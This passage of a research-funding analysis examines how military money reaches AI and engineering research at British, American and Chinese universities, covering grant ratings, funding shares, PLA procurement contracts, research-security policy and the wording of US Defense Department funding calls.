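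| Lower risk | No obvious military or dual-use application in autonomous technology | A framework for regulating autonomous technology |
| Insufficient information | Too little in public to decide | A project with a one-sentence description |

The total of 65 is not a count of weapons projects. The medium category is broad enough to include a good deal of ordinary robotics, and Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the Ministry of Defence did not intend any of its current projects to produce a lethal autonomous weapon.

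The source of funding is also one of the rating criteria. Two teams could do the same work on sensors and get different ratings because Dstl paid one and a maker of hospital scanners paid the other. This is reasonable if the aim is to guess who will use the results. But nobody can use the ratings to show that defence money makes research more military, because defence funding itself counts towards a more military rating.

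In other ways the count is probably too low. It excludes basic research on subjects such as quantum computing, and the researchers, who had limited time, believed the same institutions were doing significantly more relevant work than they had found. They looked at one period and only at institutions with known military links, so they could not tell whether such research was growing or how common it was elsewhere. The count also predates AiTASHA and the recent sandpits, so it is now a historical baseline, useful mainly if somebody repeats it with the same criteria.

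### The Department of Defense's share of American university research

In fiscal year 2024, the US Department of Defense funded $10.2 billion of the $117.6 billion that American universities spent on research and development, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). That was 8.7% of the total and 15.7% of the federally funded part. The Department of Health and Human Services funded more than three times as much.

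The department's share has risen slowly. In 2014 it provided $4.9 billion, or 7.3% of the total, slightly less than the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic science outside medicine. By 2024 it was providing about 40% more than the NSF. Its spending at universities grew by 12.5% that year, compared with 8.1% for university research as a whole.

The average combines fields in which the department's share differs greatly. NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* gives each agency's spending by subject, and the department's share is its spending on a subject divided by the total for that subject.

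| Field, fiscal year 2024 | All university R&D ($ million) | Paid for by DoD ($ million) | DoD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | 2,054 | 1,064 | 52% |
| Electrical, electronic and communications engineering | 4,416 | 1,939 | 44% |
| Mechanical engineering | 2,573 | 874 | 34% |
| Computer and information sciences | 3,956 | 1,151 | 29% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1,165 | 202 | 17% |
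| Physics | 3,107 | 496 | 16% |
| Life sciences | 66,821 | 1,851 | 3% |
| Humanities | 926 | 8 | 1% |

The department is the largest federal funder of computer science, paying for 44% of the federally funded work, compared with 35% for the NSF. The survey doesn't list AI separately, and much AI research takes place in engineering departments, so the share for AI could be higher or lower than 29%.

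Most computer scientists have less contact with the military than these figures suggest, because a few institutions get much of the money. According to NCSES, Johns Hopkins University spent $1.8 billion from the DoD in 2024 and the Georgia Institute of Technology spent $922 million, together 27% of all the DoD money that universities spent. Johns Hopkins includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, which is very large and works mainly on national security. Excluding Johns Hopkins lowers the department's share of all university research funding from 8.7% to 7.4%.

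The Applied Physics Laboratory is a university affiliated research center, a laboratory that a university runs under a long-term arrangement with the DoD and that can hold secret information. UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026) puts the number of these centres at 15. Their scientists work for a university, but many have jobs that exist only because the military wants the work done. Military funding can hardly redirect these scientists' research, since they were not hired to pursue their own interests.

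The survey also counts the military's own schools as universities. The Uniformed Services University of the Health Sciences, which trains military doctors, spent $470 million of DoD money in 2024. Together with the Naval Postgraduate School, the Air Force Institute of Technology, the Air Force Academy and the Military Academy at West Point, it spent about $640 million, or 6% of the DoD money in the survey.

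Newer figures from individual universities suggest that the large laboratories account for much of the recent growth. The University of Texas at Austin, which runs one of the 15 centres, spent $393 million from the DoD in fiscal 2025, up from $249 million the year before. That $144 million increase is almost as large as the rise in its total federal research spending. The university is also developing advanced semiconductors for the department, which may explain some of the increase.

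Penn State's research spending rose by $32.2 million in 2025–26, while spending at its Applied Research Laboratory, which the DoD largely funds, rose by $48.2 million (Penn State, 2026). Research spending in the rest of the university must therefore have fallen by about $16 million. Penn State as a whole became more dependent on defence, but this could have happened even if no one in its chemistry or computer science departments changed topic.

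### How much Carnegie Mellon gets

The DoD's share of research spending at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, one of the leading universities for AI, varies widely depending on the record used. The local news site PublicSource puts it at 43% for fiscal 2022, based on the university's own figures, and *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* puts it at 42%. But in the federal survey for 2024, the DoD paid for $107 million of the university's research, which is 21% of the $505 million total in NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

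| Record | Money from DoD | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| University figures, fiscal 2022 | Nearly $200 million of $466 million | What the university says it spent on research |
| Federal survey of universities, fiscal 2024 | $107 million of $505 million | Spending that the university reports, without federally funded centres |
| Federal survey of agencies, fiscal 2024 | $30 million of $174 million in federal money | What agencies report committing to the university that year |
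| Active awards that PublicSource found | About $1.1 billion in contracts and $121 million in grants | The full value of awards that run for several years |

Much of the difference between 43% and 21% is probably due to the Software Engineering Institute, a centre for cybersecurity and AI engineering research that Carnegie Mellon runs for the DoD. It is one of the department's ten "federally funded research and development centers", which the government surveys separately from universities. The federal survey also counts research that Carnegie Mellon paid for itself ($125 million in 2024), which lowers the military share.

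The $30 million comes from NCSES's *Federal obligations for science and engineering research and development*, for which agencies report the money they have committed. An agency may commit money in one year that the university spends over the next three, and some military money reaches universities through companies or other universities. The two surveys should therefore not match exactly, but a gap of more than three to one is still surprising.

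National figures have the same problem. NCSES puts the DoD's commitments to universities in 2024 at $5.1 billion, half of what the universities reported spending. Only $2.3 billion of that was for research, and the other $2.9 billion was for developing technology and major systems. NCSES also warns that, because of reporting errors, its 2020 figure for DoD support to universities is too low by an unknown amount.

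Leaving out the federally funded centres matters even more at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which runs Lincoln Laboratory. The survey of universities shows MIT spending $135 million from the DoD in 2024. PublicSource found that the department had committed about $18 billion to MIT since fiscal 2008, an average of more than $1 billion a year. NCSES's *Federally financed R&D expenditures from federal agencies*, which appears to cover these centres nationwide, records $7.1 billion from the DoD in 2025. Universities run only some of the centres, so only part of that sum belongs in the university total.

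At Carnegie Mellon, contracts are worth about nine times as much as grants. The largest awards, worth more than $1 billion, are for the Software Engineering Institute. A $13.4 million contract is for AI to help the Army protect soldiers, and others pay for a portable artificial lung and automated care of the wounded. One grant of about $780,000 is for "network optimization problems", a description too vague to show what the work is for. The university's spokesperson, Peter Kerwin, says that it does no weapons research and that academics choose whether to seek the department's money.

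### Who gets the grants and who writes the papers

Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, look at how the department's academic links are spread. Both use data that are now several years old.

CSET's *Spurring Science* examined US government grants from 2017 to May 2023. About a quarter of the grants from each of the Army, Navy and Air Force were for AI research, compared with roughly 9% across the whole government. The government-wide share barely changed over five years, so there was no sign of a general shift towards AI grants up to 2023.

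CSET also found that 61% of AI grant recipients were repeat recipients. This is only weak evidence for sorting, because a repeat recipient could be a researcher who changed topic to win the second grant. Some recipients may also be whole universities, and almost any large university would be a repeat recipient.

The other study traces links through publications instead of money. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (Probasco and Toney, 2024) covers 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author from a military laboratory, hospital or school, or from a research centre tied to the Department of Defense. Probasco and Toney cleaned up the institutions' names for about 100,000 of these papers and examined who the other co-authors were.

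About 31% of the papers had an author from outside the department's network, and 83% of those included someone from a university. So military scientists write with academics fairly often, on roughly 26,000 papers in this set. Five of the ten universities that co-wrote the most papers had their own DoD-affiliated research centre. These collaborations may come more from long institutional relationships than from open competitions, although a university strong in radar would probably attract both the centre and the co-authors.

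Medicine was surprisingly prominent. The Air Force produced the most papers, followed by military health institutions, which produced more than the Army or Navy. Doctors at teaching hospitals have good reasons to publish, and research on wounds is less sensitive than research on weapons. Anyone judging the department's interests from its papers would therefore overestimate its interest in medicine relative to missiles.

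Probasco and Toney left out papers that the DoD funded but no DoD researcher co-wrote, because authors report their funding inconsistently. This excludes most of what people mean by military funding of universities, such as the work of a MURI team whose members are all at universities. The results describe how military scientists collaborate and can't be used to estimate how much academic research the department pays for.

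### What the records leave out

British contracts are harder to find than British grants. Gateway to Research covers money from UKRI, but Dstl can also commission work directly from a university. The 2017 Southampton project on intelligence analysis is known from a department web page that names Dstl as the funder. A university that preferred not to publicise its military work would have no reason to put up such a page.

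Secret work is, almost by definition, missing from the public record. In the United States, most published papers probably come from basic and applied research, while the results of later stages are often classified. Unclassified work can also go unpublished. Probasco and Toney point out that scientists at military centres may get more credit for a private report to their sponsor than for a journal article, and that they often need approval to publish.

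Grant records also fail to show how much help in kind a project received. The AiTASHA sandpit took more than 1,500 hours of people's time, according to Dstl, and some of those hours came from government scientists and officials. Their time may have shaped the project more than the money did, but the grant does not list it. Records can also overstate a partner's help. A partner that signs a letter of support, promises ten days of advice and then loses interest is still listed alongside a laboratory that sent two engineers for a year.

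The most serious gap is what academics would have studied without the funding, and the sandpit offers a possible comparison. Only two projects won money, so some of the academics probably went home without any, and EPSRC knows who they were. If they had returned to medical statistics by 2030 while the winners were publishing on intelligence analysis, the grants would probably have made the difference. If both groups were working on defence, either the week changed their interests or they had those interests when they applied. The comparison would be rough, because the numbers would be small and the reviewers presumably picked the stronger teams, but it would still be better evidence of whether funding redirected research than the list of grants is.

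Grant records also leave out people who refuse grants. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, does not take the department's money and prefers to invent "technologies that you hope get used". He told PublicSource that many of his colleagues could not do the same because they have to raise their own research funds. Some of those colleagues presumably appear in the department's records as willing recipients.

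## China's defence-linked universities and state laboratories

Chinese leaders have long tried to make military and civilian industries share technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced its present form, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. Deng mainly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to help China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

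Technology is still supposed to move in both directions between the defence and civilian sectors. The defence industry regulator and the patent office published *国防科技工业知识产权转化目录* (2018), a catalogue of 340 patents, copyrights and trademarks from the defence industry that civilian companies might want to use. They chose the entries from suggestions by the state arms conglomerates, the academy that develops nuclear weapons and the universities under the industry ministry. The state counts those universities as part of the defence industry, at least for this purpose. A State Council guideline from the same period presented military-civil fusion largely as a source of economic growth, as Hu (2017) reported in *More military technologies targeted for civilian sector to boost economy*.

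*The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, which covered 2016 to 2020, lists universities among the bodies already practising fusion with good results. But it also lists many problems. In CSET's translation, the policy "lacks top-level design and macro-level coordination", the incentives were insufficient, and the criteria for transferring research results were unclear. Officials may have exaggerated these problems to get money or authority to fix them. Still, the complaints suggest that the state does not simply tell academics what to study. The plan is also old, and McFaul and colleagues note that the government has used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, although its aims seem unchanged.

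### Universities and laboratories with a defence role

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are public universities that work closely with the PLA: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whereas civilian universities generally answer to the Ministry of Education or a local government. The PLA also runs its own universities.

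A much larger group of universities has a looser tie to the defence system. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), which regulates the defence industry, helps to supervise at least 58 civilian universities, according to *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that keeps a public database of Chinese universities' military links, puts the number at 68 or more, but it also counts universities that the government describes as part of the defence system. The group includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the country's main centres of AI research. Joint supervision gives the regulator a say in how a university is run, but it doesn't show how many of its departments do defence work. In a large university, most may do none.

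The state also designates individual laboratories, many of them on campuses. In a study for the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit, Stoff and colleagues distinguish four types.

| Type of laboratory | Who runs it or where it is | Connection to defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence science and technology key laboratory | Set up by SASTIND and the PLA's equipment department | "Defence" is in the official Chinese title |
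| Defence core discipline laboratory | Mostly at the Seven Sons | Works on one field of defence technology; may have a lower rank |
| Ministry of Education "Type B" key laboratory | Ministry of Education | Certified as mainly doing defence research |
| State key laboratory under SASTIND | SASTIND | Supports the defence industry, but the title omits "national defence" |

Foreign researchers can easily miss a laboratory's defence designation. Only two of the 45 defence laboratories that Stoff and colleagues found on papers with American co-authors use "defense" in any version of their English names. Stoff and colleagues believe the omission is deliberate. China is also merging its civilian and defence laboratories into a single national system, which will probably make them harder to tell apart.

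The classification sometimes depends on judgment too. The laboratory with the most American co-authors, the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University, appears on 285 of the 1,793 papers in the study. Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that no current authoritative source explicitly calls it a national defence laboratory. They classify it as one because of its work for the PLA, particularly on aerospace materials. About a sixth of the papers in the study therefore depend on this judgment, which may well be right.

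Some designated laboratories also study civilian subjects, such as renewable energy and environmental science. Stoff and colleagues argue that American partners must assume that a defence laboratory will look for military uses in everything it does. This rule is sensible for someone worried about espionage, but it can't help establish what the laboratory's researchers chose to study, because it presumes a military interest in all their work.

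### Universities that sell AI to the military

Outsiders learn about Chinese military research mainly from lists of laboratories, the acknowledgements in published papers, and procurement notices, in which the PLA announces what it is buying and from whom. The notices are the best source on AI because they show that someone in the military wanted the work.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, such as the words for "neural network" and "swarm", and had a language model check each notice against a definition of AI. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. The definition was broad and included data processing and any hardware that might use AI, such as drones, but not medical systems.

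The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 55 were research institutions, mostly civilian universities, and together the 55 won 423 contracts. The Seven Sons won 114 and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, so about half of the 423 went to other institutions, including some with no well-known military links.

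| University | AI-related contracts, 2023–24 | Known defence tie or ASPI risk rating | Example of a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 33 | One of the Seven Sons | A decision and control system that combines people and machines |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | 15 | Jointly supervised by SASTIND | Controlling a neural network that makes decisions |
| Harbin Engineering | 10 | One of the Seven Sons | Replanning missions for swarms of underwater vehicles |
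| Tsinghua | 7 | "Very high" risk | Software that generates virtual targets for drones |
| Beijing Jiaotong | 7 | "Medium" risk | Measuring uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning |
| East China Normal | 5 | "Low" risk | Software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings |
| Beijing University of Technology | 3 | Not in ASPI's database at the time | A prototype for navigating in a swarm |

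ASPI's ratings estimate the risk to foreign partners. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 29 had a "high" or "very high" rating, 14 had a lower one and eight were missing from the database. A foreign university that checked ASPI's list before signing an agreement would therefore have had little or no warning about 22 of them. According to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, ASPI has since expanded the database, and dozens of leading universities have deepened their research partnerships with state arms makers.

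Some of the contracts are for general methods that a civilian laboratory might have developed anyway, such as ways for a machine to understand its surroundings, which a delivery robot also needs. Others are plainly military. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong has contracts for a maritime "kill web" (a network that connects sensors to weapons), for tracking fast-moving targets and for rapidly generating designs for underwater drones. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the civilian universities' contracts were not for basic research. MURI grants, by contrast, fund basic research.

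The known sums are small. The research institutions' contracts totalled $43.4 million, but 36% of the notices gave no value. If the missing contracts were of average size (about $161,000), the total would be about $68 million over two years. Carnegie Mellon alone spent $107 million of DoD money in 2024, though across all subjects, not just AI. State-owned companies' contracts were on average more than four times as large as those of research institutions.

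These figures leave out secret contracts and cover only a small fraction of the PLA's published purchases. McFaul and colleagues warn that the notices may not be representative even of its AI purchases. They also can't tell whether military-civil fusion caused civilian universities to take part. They have no comparable figures from before 2023, and a large set of notices is missing for January to April 2023. The number of notices for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, so the PLA was probably buying more AI, but this is weak evidence that universities were more willing to supply it.

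Like British grant records, the notices don't show whether the money changed what anyone researched. A team at East China Normal University might have worked on robot navigation for years before the PLA bought its software.

### American military money and Chinese co-authors

*Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged funding or support from the US Department of Defense and had co-authors in China. More than 700 of them had a co-author from what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base".

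The committee searched a commercial database of publications for these papers and then investigated the Chinese institutions, mostly using Chinese-language sources. Its definition of the defence base covers the PLA, the Seven Sons, a similar group of weapons universities, designated defence laboratories, arms companies, the intelligence services and every university that SASTIND helps to supervise. The last category makes the total much harder to interpret, because a paper counts if, for example, one author works on quantum materials at Shanghai Jiao Tong, even if that author has never done anything for the military.

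In one of the committee's cases, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote a paper with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. The paper was about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The model is useful for both planning drone missions and managing warehouse stock. But the US Navy grant behind the paper was titled "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", so the American funder, at least, had a military use in mind.

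The committee also obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. The document credits the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. This is more direct evidence of military benefit than a co-authored paper, although people who write official accounts of a partnership have reason to make it sound important.

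The reported totals differ. The committee's report refers to more than 300 grants, while Marine Corps Times reported about 700. The press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 papers with defence-linked partners and more than $2.5 billion in funding. *Containment Breach*, a later investigation by the same committee and the House intelligence committee, found about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners and Department of Energy support. Again, about half involved the defence base.

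Stoff and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting only the designated laboratories. Of the 1,793 papers they counted from January 2019 to July 2025, 313 acknowledged American federal money. The grants behind those papers were worth at least $943.5 million, nearly 72% of it from the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). That total includes the full value of every grant mentioned. If a $5 million grant led to 50 papers and one had a co-author at a Chinese defence laboratory, the whole $5 million would count. The total therefore measures the grants supporting the American researchers involved, and the joint work itself may have cost a small part of it.

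A few people can also have a large effect on the count. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had 88 of these papers, more than any other American university. Most came from one senior academic's collaboration with a group at the powder metallurgy laboratory, and that collaboration seems to have begun before 2010.

COGR, an association of American research universities, objects to this use of publications. In a response to Stoff and colleagues that also criticises the House report, it argues that co-authorship doesn't show how close a collaboration was, or whether there was any meaningful collaboration. Authors may also have moved since doing the research, so the affiliation on a paper can be misleading. One of the House committee's cases might be an example, because the Chinese link was a postdoctoral researcher with positions at both Brown University and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

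COGR also notes that the papers from 2019 and 2020 predate the presidential memorandum of January 2021 that set up the current American rules on research security. This is a good reason not to treat the whole total as a failure of those rules. The argument is weaker for recent papers, since Stoff and colleagues found only a modest fall in 2024 and no sign of a larger one in the first half of 2025. COGR replies that universities and agencies have only recently begun to put the rules into practice.

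The two investigations are not independent. Stoff and Eads contributed data and software to the House report, and COGR notes that a lead investigator for the House committee also co-wrote the laboratory study. This overlap doesn't make the counts wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced them.

### The effects of American security policy

American officials used to see research with China partly as a way to expose their scientists to new problems and data, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. That view weakened in the mid-2010s. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions meant to stop the theft of American technology. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) notes that researchers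 often cite the programme as a major reason why scientists in the two countries work together less.

China's joint papers with other countries fell sharply in 2021, most steeply with the United States. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) presents this as direct evidence of political tension, but the pandemic probably explains a good part of it, because lockdowns and illness were disrupting research at the time and papers with other countries fell too. Politics is a more likely reason for the steeper fall with the United States.

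The investigations frightened people. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) brings together survey results in which 42.1% of scientists reported that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay in the United States, and 38.4% reported more difficulty getting research money because of their race, nationality or country of origin. As with sorting, scientists who leave can change what the country researches without changing their own topics.

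In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge proposed international research projects. They described a hypothetical NSF proposal to 7,154 scientists working in the United States and to 1,249 officials, think tank staff and scholars of international relations. The proposal had met the standards of peer review, and the work was neither secret nor subject to export controls. They randomly varied the research field and whether the foreign partners were in Germany or China.

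| Respondents and partner country | Fund | Fund with conditions | Do not fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, Germany | 47.5% | 50.9% | 1.9% |
| Scientists, China | 29.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |
| Policy community, Germany | 68.2% | 29.6% | 2.3% |
| Policy community, China | 27.6% | 59.8% | 12.6% |

The proposals were identical except for the country, so the country caused the difference. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain it, because the difference was about the same among scientists who had worked with people in China before and persisted among Asian scientists. Scientists' most common condition for Chinese partners was that they have no military affiliation.

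The experiment has some weaknesses. Only about 4.5% of invited scientists completed the survey, and respondents were not spending real money. Germany is also a close American ally, so a comparison with Brazil or India might have produced a smaller gap. The gap was similar for batteries, biotechnology and robotics, and slightly smaller for environmental science. If real reviewers behave the same way, they will probably affect whom American scientists work with more than what those scientists study.

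Policy has since become stricter than most of these respondents wanted. In December 2025, after the House report, the Pentagon decided to bar companies on its list of Chinese military companies from fundamental research awards and to improve its vetting, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* describes how, by May 2026, parts of the National Institutes of Health were telling researchers to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution. In July, Mervis (2026) reported in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* on a plan that goes well beyond the conditions most scientists in the experiment favoured. Two years earlier, the NSF's head of research security had argued against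 aiming for "zero risk".

A wider rule, which would give political appointees more authority over grants and restrict foreign collaboration across the government, was due to take effect in October 2026. The Senate passed a measure to block it until 11 December, according to the state newspaper China Daily. The House committee also wants Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act. COGR says that the act would deny federal money to any scientist who had collaborated in the previous five years with someone "affiliated with a hostile foreign entity", and that supervising a doctoral student could count as collaboration.

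These rules could redirect American research as well as stop it. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows American scientists who had Chinese collaborators between 2009 and 2013, and compares them with scientists who had collaborators in other foreign countries. It measures their funding and their "pivot size", or how far they moved from their earlier topics, and treats such moves as a way of adapting to geopolitical tension. This is close to the design needed to test for redirection, but it tests the effects of American policy on researchers in the United States, so it can't show how the Chinese state affects researchers in China.

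### Does China direct topics more tightly?

There is good evidence for the common claim that the Chinese state directs academic research more tightly than Western governments do, if this means control over institutions. An industry ministry responsible for defence production oversees seven large universities, its defence regulator has a say in dozens more, and the state gives specific campus laboratories a military purpose. The United States has university laboratories that exist to serve the military, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, but the Department of Defense does not supervise Johns Hopkins itself. The British government has put comparable pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, but that is a single institute.

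There is much less evidence about research topics. McFaul and colleagues show that civilian academics in China do military AI work, but American academics do too, often with Department of Defense money. The published Chinese contracts are too small to show that China's AI researchers depend more on military money than American ones do. Secret contracts or ordinary state grants with a military purpose might change this conclusion.

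Most of the notices are for competitions, so the contracts also don't look much like orders from above. Research institutions won about 61% of the contracts on which they are known to have bid, much the same as companies. The real success rate must be lower, since a notice lists no more than three bidders. University leaders may press their staff to bid, but a university that has to compete for a $160,000 contract is in a similar position to many American engineering professors.

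Defence funding may redirect little research at the Seven Sons or the Applied Physics Laboratory, since engineers who join a weapons research centre presumably expect to work on weapons. The civilian universities would be a better test because the procurement notices name some of the losing bidders, so their later papers could be compared with the winners'. This comparison would still miss any influence that had already reached both groups, for example through decisions years earlier about which laboratories to build and whom to hire.

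## What military funding calls ask AI researchers to do

The US government publishes the DoD's funding calls in bulk on grants.gov. These calls show what the department hoped academics would offer, whereas Chinese procurement notices show what the military bought from universities. Widder and colleagues used 16 years of these American calls to study how the department presents military problems to AI researchers. They argue that officials and academics recruit each other into a shared research agenda, a process they call "mutual enlistment".

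### How the study chose what to read

Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls from across the federal government. They kept the 9,292 from the DoD, then narrowed these to 7,187 PDF documents, dated from late 2007 to late 2023. The non-PDF files were mostly budgets, worksheets and templates. Some Word documents did contain grant text, but a PDF in the set usually repeated it.

Widder and colleagues used three computer tools to explore the documents. A searchable database let them look up keywords and filter by date or agency. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, such as the year, to identify programmes that the department reissues regularly. A topic model sorted passages into themes based on words that tend to appear together. They set the model to produce 40 themes because with fewer the themes were too broad, and with more they were too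 narrow to recognise.

The researchers used the software only to choose which calls to read. They drew their conclusions by reading those calls closely, which is why they call the study interpretive, and they describe the findings as indicative. Their examples prove that the DoD has issued certain kinds of call, but the study doesn't show how common such calls are.

Much of the study covers three programmes that the Department of Defense classes as basic research. MURI funds university teams, while the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship gives large grants to individual academics. In 2024 the department named 11 new fellows and offered them up to $33 million in total (Department of Defense, *DOD Announces 2024 Vannevar Bush Fellows to Pursue Breakthrough Research*, 2024). The Minerva Research Initiative funded university social science related to national security until the department closed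 it in 2025.

### Battlefield uses in basic research calls

The 2024 fellowship call invites "blue sky" research, but its neuroscience section suggests the work could lead to brain-machine interfaces that integrate "warfighters and future AI agents". An Army call for historically Black colleges asks for research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and mentions "field artillery targeting" as a possible use. Another basic research call concerns an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of military devices that would react faster than people can. That call also offers a route to further money for applied research.

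Some calls cover basic and applied research with little distinction between them. The Navy wanted both kinds for its future uses of AI, including training environments that test warfighters' skills. The Air Force's Munitions Directorate asked for ways to train target-recognition software on artificial images so that it would work on real ones.

These phrases show why the department was willing to pay, but they would affect some researchers more than others. A physicist who studies how laser light scatters in fog could do the same experiments for artillery or for self-driving cars. A designer of brain-machine interfaces would have to decide fairly early whether the user was a paralysed patient or a soldier directing AI agents.

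### The "one small problem" pattern

Widder and colleagues noticed a pattern in many calls that they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a technique, name something it can't yet do, and offer money to fix it. In a 2021 MURI topic, they credit reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubt that it works on "problems of practical interest". In a 2011 topic, they object that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people, and in a 2015 topic, that it assumes a stable world.

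They argue that the praise makes past spending look worthwhile and the gap steers the next round of research towards military conditions. There could always be more work for such a programme to fund.

In March 2025, after the study had ended, the Department of Defense issued a MURI call that included a topic on generative AI. Officials wrote that these models "took the world by storm" but are unreliable and make up convincing falsehoods. They suggested designing a set of quick tests for the models, much as doctors use tests to detect brain disorders that they don't fully understand. They also wanted tools to monitor a model continuously for tampering, and asked which parts of the evaluation people could safely leave to AI. They warned that letting the models evaluate themselves might create "an AI Frankenstein".

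This description does not mention any military use. Hospitals and banks also need to know when a model's output is made up, and a researcher could do most of the suggested work for either. Nearly every user of the technology has this "small problem".

The pattern is also common outside military funding. Most research proposals explain what existing methods can and can't do, because funders have no reason to pay for work that existing methods can already do. To show that the pattern is distinctively military, Widder and colleagues would have needed to compare the DoD's calls with civilian ones. They could have done this, since 36,883 of the calls they originally downloaded came from other agencies.

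### From doubts about deep learning to AI as a goal

In 2017 and 2018, officials doubted that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, would be much use in war. In calls from those years, they described its "crippling fragility" and suggested that it needed too much data to control military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it.

By 2020 the tone of the funding calls had changed. In a MURI topic that year, the US Department of Defense cited the success of autonomous cars on American roads, although no such car had yet gone beyond limited trials. It also acknowledged that tiny changes in conditions could defeat deep learning. In a 2021 topic, it predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but cited no evidence. Widder and colleagues criticise this confidence, but it looks less rash now than when they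 published in 2024, because AI has improved so much since.

AI has been described as a "durable frame", meaning a way of thinking about problems that persists across several years of funding calls. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and other systems on course, had this role in MURI in the late 2000s, and network science and big data replaced it around 2012. AI became more prominent after 2021, and by the 2024 fellowship call it appeared in the sections on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science.

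The fellowship's neuroscience section shows the change. In 2016 officials wanted research that would help warfighters think clearly and cope emotionally despite lack of sleep and a growing volume of data from their weapons. They also wanted brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later years they were still worried about information overload, but the rest of the section was about AI. They now hoped studying the brain would inspire new kinds of AI, and the 2023 call suggested that neuroscience could help "make giant steps towards general AI". The interfaces were now meant to connect warfighters to AI systems rather than treat injuries.

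A neuroscientist working on brain injury would have found the 2016 call much more inviting than the later ones. It is harder to tell whether anyone changed research topic as a result. The DoD publishes the fellows' names, but it chooses so few each year, across all the sciences, that only one or two are likely to be neuroscientists.

The interest in brains continued in the 2025 MURI call, which includes a topic on brain-inspired robots. It describes waves of activity that travel across the cortex and might help artificial networks to learn faster. Judging by their titles, only about five of the call's 22 topics are mainly about AI or machines that learn. Others are about the upper atmosphere, ocean currents and the breakdown of plastics. AI sometimes appears as a method in topics from other fields. For instance, officials suggest using deep learning to design tiny optical structures.

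### DARPA's plans for the battlefield

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky new technology for the Defense Department, is more explicit about fighting. Widder and colleagues searched its funding calls for the term "AI" and got 101 results, dated from March 2010 to June 2023. They then discussed those that mention both AI and a battlefield use.

| Call | What DARPA wanted | The remaining problem |
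|---|---|---|
| Mind's Eye, 2010 | A camera for unmanned ground vehicles that recognises actions, such as a car approaching a checkpoint, and sends text alerts | Computer vision relied on statistics from test datasets and did not model how people understand a scene |
| Real Time Machine Learning, 2019 (with the National Science Foundation) | Energy-efficient hardware that learns from a continuous stream of data | Systems had trouble taking in new data in the field |
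| Emotion recognition fellowships, 2020 | An estimate of the emotions of a person wearing a head-mounted camera | The camera does not show the wearer's face |
| Environment-driven Conceptual Learning, 2022 | Software that helps analysts interpret images and video, and learns new concepts from them | Machines could not represent enough knowledge without human help |
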